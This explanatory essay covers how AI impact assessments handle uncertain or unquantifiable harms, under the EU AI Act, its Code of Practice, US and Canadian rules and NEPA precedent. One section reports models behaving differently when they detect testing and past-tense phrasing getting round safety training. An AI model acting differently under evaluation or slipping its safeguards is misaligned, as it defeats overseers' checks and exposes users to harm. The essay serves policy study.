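# Assessing harms from AI deployment when effects are uncertain or cannot be quantified

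## What can an impact assessment of an AI system fail to know?

An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's possible effects on people and society, which an organisation makes before putting the system into use and revises while it runs. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared five established kinds (environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights assessments) and found the same parts in each. An "actor", the body that designs or runs the system, accounts for its consequences to a "forum", a body that can judge the account and demand changes. Assessors carry out the study, and Watkins and colleagues consider their independence from both the actor and the forum crucial to the findings.

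Most impact assessments are done before deployment, meaning before an organisation releases a system to the public, sells it or starts to use it internally. A legal duty or a voluntary policy may prompt the assessment. Sometimes it is prompted by harm that has grown too large to ignore, and it then investigates what went wrong. An assessment done before deployment informs the decision whether to deploy and on what conditions. That decision also takes account of benefits. *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, distinguishes impact assessments from risk assessments because they consider benefits as well as harms. Whoever approves a system has judged that its benefits are worth its harms, and that judgement is only as reliable as their knowledge of the harms.

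### Risk, and four gaps in it

Assessors usually express that knowledge as risk, the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk this way, and Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the reasoning that usually goes with the definition: the probability serves as a weight on the severity, so that a grave but unlikely harm can matter as much as a slight and common one. For a list of n harms, each with a probability p and a severity s, the simplest version is a sum:

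expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

The sum can fail because an assessor knows a probability only roughly, has no credible probability at all, has no unit for measuring severity, or has left a harm off the list.

Knowing a probability only roughly is the mildest of these problems. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, gives the example of a hazard with a probability between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 and 10 million people exposed, which works out to between 250 and 500 people harmed. The range is wide, but an official can plan for it, and more data should narrow it.

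Assessment is harder when the evidence doesn't support even a range. This condition is named after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He called the rest "uncertainty" and traced it to uniqueness, because nobody can work out a frequency for a situation without a group of similar ones. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them credible probabilities. Sunstein treats it as a matter of degree. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is close to ordinary risk, while one between 1% and 99% gives a regulator almost no information.

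Some theorists hold that subjective probability can in principle represent any gap in knowledge. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, an article on the governance of synthetic biology, sets out this Bayesian position. Other probability theorists reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in the values chosen. An example from the philosopher Jon Elster, which Sunstein quotes, supports the reply. A political scientist could be persuaded to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on the figure. Knight himself conceded part of the Bayesian case, writing that a person who faces a single decision does put an opinion into the form of odds and feels towards it as towards any other odds. So an assessor can nearly always produce a number, but there may be no reason for anyone else to accept it. An impact assessment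 needs such a reason because other people rely on it.

Assessors may also know how often a harm occurs but have no agreed unit for its severity. An agency could count exactly how many medical files its software has read and still have no way to quantify the loss of privacy. The Bipartisan Policy Center lists dignity and fairness alongside privacy as things that make harm from AI hard to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, add human autonomy, for which researchers have no consensus definition. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, separates questions that are not well defined, which are "literally unquantifiable", from well-defined questions that a particular assessor cannot answer in numbers with the available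 evidence. "How much dignity did claimants lose?" is not well defined, so more data would not make it possible to answer in numbers.

An assessor can choose a stand-in, such as the number of complaints. Watkins and colleagues argue that all "impacts" are stand-ins, because an institution cannot act on a harm until someone has put it into a form the institution can use. They worry that the stand-in can drift away from the harm it represents. The agency may reduce complaints, for example by making the complaint form longer, while people suffer as much as before.

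That leaves harms that nobody has listed. Writers often call this "radical uncertainty", after the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who meant something broader. *Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) applies the term to any uncertainty that people can resolve neither by looking something up nor with a known probability distribution. This includes events that nobody imagined, but also many that people did imagine. In a short piece on the book, King and Kay give COVID-19 as a classic example, although everyone knew that pandemics were likely and only the probability of that particular outbreak was unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a condition in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. "Unforeseen effect" is a plainer term for an effect that nobody had listed when the assessment was made.

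### Unquantifiable and unforeseeable

People often confuse unquantified effects with unforeseen ones, which leads to the wrong remedy. If an assessment is a table with a row for each harm and columns for probability and severity, an unquantified effect is a row with an empty cell. Everyone can see the empty cell, argue about what belongs in it, and design a safeguard against the harm without filling it. An unforeseen effect has no row, so nobody argues about it and the finished table looks complete.

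Better measurement therefore helps with empty cells but not with missing rows. Missing rows call for search, such as asking people who know the setting from a different position, and for a way to notice trouble and stop the system after deployment. A row found by searching still has empty cells. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those already observed. Writing a scenario, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, moves an event out of the unimagined group, but someone still has to estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.

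The missing-row problem is unusual in established regulation, as Carpenter and colleagues show by contrasting AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it harms a patient. They don't yet know how often this drug causes it at a given dose. Regulators know where to look, and trials supply enough cases to count. AI does not yet have the kind of vocabularies and reporting systems that make such counting possible, which Carpenter and colleagues note took medicine more than a century to build.

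An unforeseen effect may still have been foreseeable. The assessment team may have missed an effect that any claimant could have described. Such omissions are unlikely to be random. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a supervised student paper, argues that the notion of risk carries judgements about whose interests matter most and leaves out marginalised groups. If so, the effects missing from an assessment will tend to be those on people the assessor did not ask. Sunstein notes that over time ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk. This is an argument for waiting, but the same lack of information makes the drawbacks of waiting hard to estimate.

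### Why AI widens the gaps

None of this is unique to AI, and some AI systems are fairly easy to assess, such as Zanotti and colleagues' example of software built on explicit symbolic rules and used in a controlled environment. Assessment is harder for general-purpose AI systems, which can perform many kinds of task, including some they weren't specifically trained for. Zanotti and colleagues say that estimating a risk requires knowing the source of harm, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. All three are unclear when a system's uses are open-ended. Anyone can foresee that a model that writes code may be made to write malware, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to this before large-scale release.

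An AI system and its uses also change after the assessment. Users find new applications and ways of phrasing requests. Developers improve a model after its initial training or let it use more computing power when it answers. Watkins and colleagues list harms that arise when an automated decision meets social or technical circumstances its designers did not anticipate, and others that arise when separately managed systems are built on top of one another. An assessor who examines only one of these systems may find nothing wrong.

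Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a system's test results before deployment and its behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other work, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently in the two. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues also note that failing to find a risk through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, does not show that the risk is low.

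Tests on single conversations or single files cannot detect harms that arise from scale. Applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Human officials also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, whereas copies of a model repeat the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues also raise the possibility that small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they affect whole institutions. They call this highly speculative and say that methods for detecting such aggregate effects are lacking, so an assessment can list the harm but cannot estimate its likelihood or severity.

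### Two cases

Two invented cases show how these gaps occur together. In case A, a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims for refusal, and a caseworker makes the final decision. In case B, a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| What the assessor lacks | Case A: the benefits agency | Case B: the model release |
|---|---|---|
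| A precise frequency | Valid claims that the system wrongly flags | Legitimate biology questions that the safeguards wrongly block |
| A credible probability | A change in benefit rules makes the system wrong about a whole class of claimants, and nobody notices for months | A novice uses the model's help to make and release a pathogen |
| An agreed unit | The humiliation of a false accusation; the loss of privacy when software reads medical files | Public fear; a loss of trust in openly published biology |
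| The harm itself | Visible only afterwards: doctors learn which words set off flags and write vaguer notes, which mislead other doctors | Visible only afterwards: users combine the model with a laboratory tool that did not exist at release |

The examples in the bottom row don't strictly belong there, because once someone writes a harm down, it is no longer unforeseen. They stand for harms that an assessor might first learn of two years after the assessment.

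Part of Case A is ordinary risk. Suppose the agency receives a million valid claims a year, and a trial on old files suggests that the system will wrongly flag 1% to 3% of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 people a year would then face a wrongful flag. If caseworkers catch half of the errors, 5,000 to 15,000 people would lose money they are entitled to. But "half" is a guess about how caseworkers will behave once they are used to the system, which a trial on old files cannot measure.

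In case B the gravest harm is easy to name, but its probability is hard to estimate because the developer has no group of comparable attacks to count. Experiments give partial evidence at best. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That result concerned the models of the time, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have converged on a deadlier weapon. By 2025 the evidence had become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This finding reflects the limits of the tests and does not give the probability of an attack.

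### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Two further terms describe the harm itself rather than what the assessor knows about it. Catastrophic harm involves mass death or very large economic or social loss, though laws and studies use different numerical thresholds. Irreversible harm cannot be undone, or would take more resources to undo than anyone would commit. The terms often appear together, but a harm can be one without being the other.

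A claimant in case A might lose her benefit through a wrongful flag, stop buying her medicine and die. Her death would be irreversible, but it would not meet any usual threshold for a catastrophe. A fault in a widely used model might halt wages, pensions and card payments across a country for two weeks, with losses in the tens of billions. If nobody died, engineers restored the service and the state compensated households and firms, this would be a catastrophe from which the country could largely recover. An epidemic that began with the model in case B could be both irreversible and catastrophic, while a wrongful refusal that the agency corrects within days, with back pay, is neither.

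The first distinction can be unclear when a harm affects many people. Fifteen thousand wrongful refusals a year come to 150,000 over a decade. Whether that is a very large social loss depends on whether the assessor adds the cases together or considers them one at a time. An act can also be irreversible before it causes any harm. If the developer in case B publishes the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, it cannot recall the copies, even if the feared attack never happens.

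## What do today's AI rules require when effects are uncertain?

Few of the rules on impact assessment address uncertainty directly. An assessor has to infer how to handle an unforeseen or unquantified effect from the wording of other duties, such as those that specify which harms to look for and in what form to estimate them. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed duties of this kind, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices. The "provider", which develops a high-risk system, and the "deployer", which uses it, have separate duties.

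Both use the Act's definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition doesn't require a number for probability or severity, so a risk can be described as "unlikely but severe". It also doesn't include a rule for handling a harm whose probability nobody can credibly state, which depends on the articles that use the definition.

### Foreseeable risks under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management process for as long as a high-risk system is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used as intended. They must also estimate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, they must evaluate any other risks that the monitoring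 data reveal.

The law requires assessors to consider future effects only if they are "reasonably foreseeable". For misuse, the European Commission's *Recital 65* page says providers should cover uses outside the instructions that they can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose without creating duties of its own.) In case A, an overloaded caseworker who accepts every flag without reading the claim is behaving predictably, so the provider has to consider that behaviour. It is less clear whether the provider should have predicted that doctors would learn which words set off flags and write vaguer notes. The test is what a provider could reasonably have foreseen, so a provider that never spoke to a doctor can't rely on its own ignorance. If the effect was unforeseeable, the provider's duty starts only when monitoring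 reveals it.

Article 9 also excludes some foreseeable effects, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information for its users. If claimants came to distrust the agency because software reads their files, however accurately, the provider could argue that no design change would help and leave the loss of trust out of its assessment. The effect might then go unassessed unless the agency added it.

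For the risks that remain in scope, the provider must adopt measures such that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 sets no threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't explain how to add a loss of privacy to a number of wrongful refusals. A provider can therefore judge whether a harm is acceptable without quantifying it.

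Testing does require numbers. Providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have chosen beforehand. The provider in case A might set a limit of 2% on the share of valid claims that the system wrongly flags. But the trial on old files gave a range of 1% to 3%, and Article 9 doesn't specify whether a system passes when its range extends both above and below the threshold. It also doesn't specify how much safer a system should be when the evidence about it is poor. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, proposes criteria for this that would make requirements such as human oversight depend on how uncertain a risk is as well as how severe.

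### What applies in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to its second recital, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and national supervisory bodies were set up slowly. The amending articles, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

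The rules will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the agency in case A starts using its system in August 2027 and does not change the design, the duties will not bind it for three years. At 5,000 to 15,000 wrongful refusals a year, that is 15,000 to 45,000 wrongful refusals.

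One new rule in the Omnibus takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026, and uses foreseeability much more strictly. It prohibits providers from marketing certain AI systems that can produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. Regulators don't have to estimate how many images users will make or put a value on the humiliation, because legislators have already decided that the harm is grave enough to justify a ban. Regulators only have to answer factual questions about the system. This approach only works for harms that people can describe precisely in advance, so it doesn't help with unforeseen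 effects.

### The benefits agency's assessment under Article 27

Article 9 concerns the provider. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six elements of the assessment, which the agency in case A could complete as follows.

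For the first two, the agency explains that the system flags claims for refusal, that a caseworker makes the decision, and that the system will run all year. For the third, it names the groups likely to be affected. "Claimants" would be too general, because some claimants are more exposed than others, such as people whose illness is hard to document. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to consult these groups, although their members are the most likely to know about effects it has missed.

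The fourth element is the specific risks of harm to those groups. The agency can report that the system will wrongly flag 10,000 to 30,000 valid claims a year. Article 27 doesn't require a number, so the agency can describe the humiliation of a false accusation and the loss of privacy in words, without first settling the dispute over whether anyone should try to quantify such harms. It can also describe how a change in benefit rules might make the system wrong about a whole class of claimants, without stating a probability.

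The fifth element is human oversight. The agency has to describe its oversight measures, but it doesn't have to show that they work or state which of its figures are guesses. This is a weakness, because if caseworkers catch only a fifth of the errors instead of half, there will be 8,000 to 24,000 wrongful refusals a year. An official who reads "a trained caseworker reviews every flag" may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem is under control.

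The sixth element is what the agency will do if the harms occur, including its complaints procedure. This is useful even when the probability is unknown, since back pay and a quick way to switch the system off would help however often errors occurred. The agency then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products. Article 27 contains no test for when a risk is too high and doesn't require the agency to get the authority's approval. If doctors begin to write vaguer notes a year later, the agency must update its assessment only once it considers that something in it has changed.

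The Omnibus kept this assessment but allows deployers to refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this option could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. In case A, the data protection assessment would probably cover software reading medical files but could easily omit the claimant who stops buying her medicine after she is wrongly flagged.

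### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The developer in case B falls under a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. Their providers have had to assess and mitigate such risks since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the chapter's text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

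A company that signs the Code begins by identifying risks. Four must be on its list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The developer in case B therefore can't leave out biological weapons just because no such attack has happened. It must also look for further risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using incident records and information about similar models.

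Several later steps could also add to the list. Signatories gather information that doesn't depend on the particular model, for which the Code suggests forecasts, expert panels and consultations with affected communities. When they test the model, they must include open-ended tests, which have no fixed set of questions and are meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. These duties directly address harms missing from the list, whereas Article 27 only requires a deployer to write down the harms it can already name.

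Measure 2.2, which is one sentence long, requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each risk on the list, at an appropriate level of detail. The signatory decides the rest. The developer in case B might write one scenario in which a novice uses the model to correct failed laboratory work, and another in which a trained biologist uses it to make a known pathogen more dangerous.

Under Measure 3.3, signatories then build on these scenarios in a risk model, which traces the pathways from the AI model to the harm. In the novice's case, the developer would set out each necessary step, from obtaining materials to releasing the pathogen, and consider where the AI model makes a difference. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples range from a single word such as "critical" to a percentage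 range paired with a range of damage in euros.

So the developer has to make an estimate but doesn't have to invent a percentage. None of the Code's example estimates is "unknown". A developer with no credible probability for an attack may write "unlikely" because the format requires an entry. This hides the Knightian uncertainty just as a made-up percentage would, and two readers may also understand "unlikely" differently.

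The decision on release need not depend heavily on this estimate. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define "tiers" of risk by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk but don't have to. For the four compulsory risks they must use tiers, and the tiers must be measurable. Nobody can say how likely an attack is, so the Code in effect relies on how much the model helps a novice, which an experiment can partly measure. But capability is only a stand-in for harm, because it leaves out how many people want to attack and how well public health services would respond.

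The Code requires a "safety margin" to allow for doubt about the tests. Signatories must account for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, and the chance that safeguards fail. For example, suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where novices who use the model complete 60% of a set of laboratory tasks, and in its trial they complete 45%. Earlier trials understated what novices could do by up to ten percentage points, and better tools might add another ten after release. With both allowances the result is 65%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

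When a model reaches a tier, the developer applies the safeguards it has assigned to that tier and assesses the risk again. Under Measure 4.2, it may then proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take steps such as restricting access, strengthening safeguards or withholding the model. Uncertainty alone can stop a deployment under the Code, because a large enough margin can turn an acceptable test result into an unacceptable one. But the developer chooses the tiers and the size of the margin. A developer that had allowed five points for each source of doubt would have reached 55% and stayed below the tier.

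The main check on these choices is disclosure to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories send it a Model Report justifying their decision, including the safety margins, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is especially useful when effects are uncertain, because the developer commits in advance to what would change its mind. Signatories publish at most a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

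Disclosure works only if the recipient can evaluate it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They also said it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant for the Office's work, and recommended a unit to do it. Without one, the Office may be no more likely than the developer to notice a harm missing from the report.

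### Precaution in the Code's recitals

Two of the Code's recitals deal with incomplete evidence more directly than its measures do. Recital 7 invokes the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before a serious harm is scientifically established. It gives the principle an important role where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". This accurately describes case B, and a reader might expect the recital to conclude that the developer should hold the model back.

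It concludes only that signatories should extrapolate from current rates of model adoption and research progress when they identify risks. If each successive model had come closer to completing a laboratory step, the developer in case B couldn't dismiss the risk just because today's model still fails at that step. Precaution therefore adds to the risks a developer identifies, but the decision about release still follows Measures 4.1 and 4.2.

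In Recital 1, signatories recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless systemic risk can be "conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. If a simple test shows that a model can't answer even basic questions about pathogens, the developer may not need an expensive trial with novices. If the simple test is ambiguous, the developer has to use the better method. The recital places the burden of doubt on the developer by requiring more investigation, but it doesn't impose a blanket ban on releasing models whose risks remain in doubt after the best available tests. Some developers' policies and American state laws on catastrophic risk address the release of such models in more detail.

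### Rules and guidance outside the EU

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, broadly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies may support the expected benefits with metrics or qualitative analysis. They must also document potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. An agency that meets these requirements can proceed even if it records a great deal of uncertainty. An agency that doesn't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

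Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. Each answer carries points, and the total places the system in one of four levels, from effects that are brief and reversible to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. Good enough answers about safeguards reduce the score by 15%. The level determines what the department must do, such as how much outside review it needs and how far a human must be involved. Departments publish the results, so outsiders can challenge them. However, the score is exact even when the answers are guesses. A department that doesn't know whether its errors would be easy to reverse still has to choose an answer, and an optimistic one may lower the level and therefore the safeguards required.

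The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. Assessors study the context in which a system will operate, consult people it may affect, and judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale, scope and reversibility let them compare severity without a common unit. In case A, assessors could rank a wrongful refusal that leads to a death above a delayed payment without putting a monetary value on either. HUDERIA is guidance, so it does not require assessors to stop if they find a large gap in the evidence.

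The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, deals with unmeasured risks most explicitly. It warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make the risk high or low. It advises organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways of tracking risks for which no suitable metric exists. The agency in case A would then state in its assessment that nobody had measured how claimants experience a false accusation. A lack of measurement alone doesn't make a risk unacceptable, but where a risk is unacceptable, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, the framework advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage it.

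ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting AI impact assessments. Like the AI Act, it relies on foreseeability. Organisations consider a system's foreseeable uses and misuse, and their effects on individuals and societies. They set their own thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses, so two organisations could both follow the standard and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

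| Instrument | Legal force | Must assessors disclose gaps? | Are qualitative estimates allowed? | Can uncertainty alone stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly | Yes, but tests need metrics and thresholds | Only if it makes the residual risk unacceptable |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Binding from December 2027 | Not expressly | Yes | No |
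| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet duties already in force | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, through the safety margin |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Not expressly | Yes | No, an official may accept the risk |
| Canada's assessment | Binding on federal departments | Not expressly, but results are public | Yes, but answers become points | No |
| HUDERIA | Guidance | No duty | Yes | No |
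| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Yes | No, though it advises stopping if a risk is unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary standard | No legal duty | Yes | Only if the organisation's own thresholds provide for it |

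## How has environmental and health law dealt with the same problem?

Unlike most AI rules, American environmental law from 1978 to 2025 included a written instruction on what to do when information was missing. The instruction applied to reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. Agencies often lack data for these environmental impact statements because, as in an AI impact assessment, they have to predict effects before anyone can observe them.

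### The duty to forecast

An early dispute concerned the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes and which the Atomic Energy Commission was still developing. The Commission agreed to write impact statements for individual plants, but argued that a statement on the whole programme would require it "to look into the crystal ball". Judge Wright, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). He wrote that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but can't refuse to write a statement just because doing so involves some forecasting. He added that one purpose of a statement is to show how far the effects are unknown.

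The Commission's own forecasts weakened its case. It had published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000 and was using it to persuade Congress to fund the programme. The Commission put no figure on environmental costs in that analysis, although it expected about 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated radioactive waste by 2000. Wright reasoned that if its economic forecasts were accurate enough to win funding, parallel environmental forecasts would be accurate enough to plan for the waste.

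Wright found the timing of the statement harder to settle. Early in research, an assessment is little more than guesswork. By the time a technology is commercially proven, the assessment will be accurate, but people will be inclined to use the technology regardless because of the money already spent developing it. Wright told agencies to weigh how likely commercial use was and how soon it might come, how much they already knew about the effects, how far the programme was closing off alternatives, and how severe the effects might be. An agency that decided to wait had to give its reasons and reconsider regularly, perhaps every year. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the ruling a landmark because earlier litigation had mostly concerned individual projects.

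### The worst-case rule

The ruling required agencies to forecast but did not specify a method. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, set one out in regulations binding on all federal agencies. An agency had to disclose any gaps in its information. If the missing information was essential to a choice between alternatives, the agency had to obtain it unless the cost was "exorbitant". If it was, or if nobody knew how to obtain the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If the agency then went ahead, it had to provide a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

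The Council later found nothing in its official records to explain why it had chosen to require a worst-case analysis. In its proposal to drop the requirement (Federal Register, 1985), it supposed that the aim had been to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight.

Worst-case analysis could work well even with an incomplete model. *Worst Case Analyses*, by the legal scholar Valerie Fogleman, describes a plan for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, where a tanker might spill its whole cargo. The Army Corps of Engineers could model only the first 24 hours of such a spill, but a federal appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis anyway because the Corps could combine its model with existing data on the bay's tides and currents. The result would still be uncertain, but it would help an official decide whether to build the port.

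The Council based its case for repeal on a different dispute, over herbicides on federal forest land. A court had ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write a worst-case analysis that assumed the herbicides caused cancer in people. The Bureau objected that no credible data showed they could cause cancer at any dose. The parties therefore disagreed about whether the harm could happen at all, whereas in Galveston everyone accepted that spilled oil does damage and the open question was how far it would spread.

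The Council also objected that a worst case has no limit, because adding another variable can always make a scenario worse. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, told the Council that its rule had no discernible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, so it was unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". These are good objections to requiring a worst case, but weaker ones to requiring a bad case within stated limits, which is roughly what the court requested in Galveston.

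### The four steps of 1986

The Council replaced the rule in April 1986. Its explanation in the Federal Register (1986) endorsed the old rule's goals but called worst-case analysis an unproductive method that could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to obtain essential information if the cost was not exorbitant. If they couldn't obtain it, they had to take four steps in the impact statement:

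1. State that the information is incomplete or unavailable.
2. Explain how it is relevant to evaluating reasonably foreseeable, significant harm.
3. Summarise the existing credible scientific evidence.
4. Evaluate the possible effects, using theoretical approaches or research methods "generally accepted in the scientific community".

The rule also defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include catastrophic effects with a low probability, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture, and was within the "rule of reason". Under the rule of reason, which comes from court decisions including Wright's, agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. The Council read "scientific" broadly, to mean evidence from methodical study, and NEPA already covers economic, social and historical effects. Agencies had to include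 responsible opposing views in the evidence, but could then choose the view they found most persuasive.

Agencies no longer had to state a probability, but the Council encouraged them to do so when the figure was reasonably reliable and helped readers put the analysis in perspective. Making the estimate optional suits Knightian uncertainty better than requiring it, as the EU Code of Practice does.

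The test for catastrophes is harder to apply than it looks. In reply to one comment, the Council said that missing information triggers the duty, and that credibility is only a standard for the evidence an agency uses. But an unlikely catastrophe counts as reasonably foreseeable only if credible evidence supports the analysis of it. Whoever judges credibility therefore decides whether the agency has to evaluate such a catastrophe at all.

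### Objections to the change

The Council received 184 comments on its proposal, most of which supported an amendment. That majority is weak evidence of the rule's merits, since 81 comments came from business and industry and only 30 from public interest groups. Opponents predicted that the change would weaken environmental protection. The Council replied that the new approach was "less sensational" but more careful, and would give officials more accurate information. It denied that the rule gave an "escape route" to agencies that had been reluctant to discuss bad outcomes.

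Fogleman thought that it did. She argued that an agency that didn't find the evidence of a harm credible could comply just by disclosing what information was missing and stating its relevance. The requirement to include opposing views limits this freedom, but the agency also decides which opponents are responsible. The worst-case rule had been clumsy, but it had made agencies describe outcomes they would rather have left out.

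Other critics objected that agencies would no longer have to weigh the need for a project against its possible harm while they wrote the statement. The Council answered that officials could do this better once the analysis was finished. It agreed that they must then count uncertainty against the project, and said they could delay or cancel it because too little was known. This order is sensible, but it also means that an agency can publish a full account of what it doesn't know before anyone has to say how much uncertainty is acceptable.

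Commenters asked the Council to cover probable but mild or chronic harms as well as unlikely catastrophes. The Council replied that an agency probably isn't short of information about a highly probable effect. This reply seems mistaken. In Case A, the benefits agency can be almost certain that false accusations will humiliate some claimants without knowing how deeply, for how long, or whether they will stop applying for help.

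### What the courts required

In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant environmental effect. The Commission had acknowledged that this was uncertain, but judged the uncertainty too small to affect the licensing of any single plant. The Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". So an agency could assume that a harm was zero as long as it was open about its doubts and gave a reasoned explanation.

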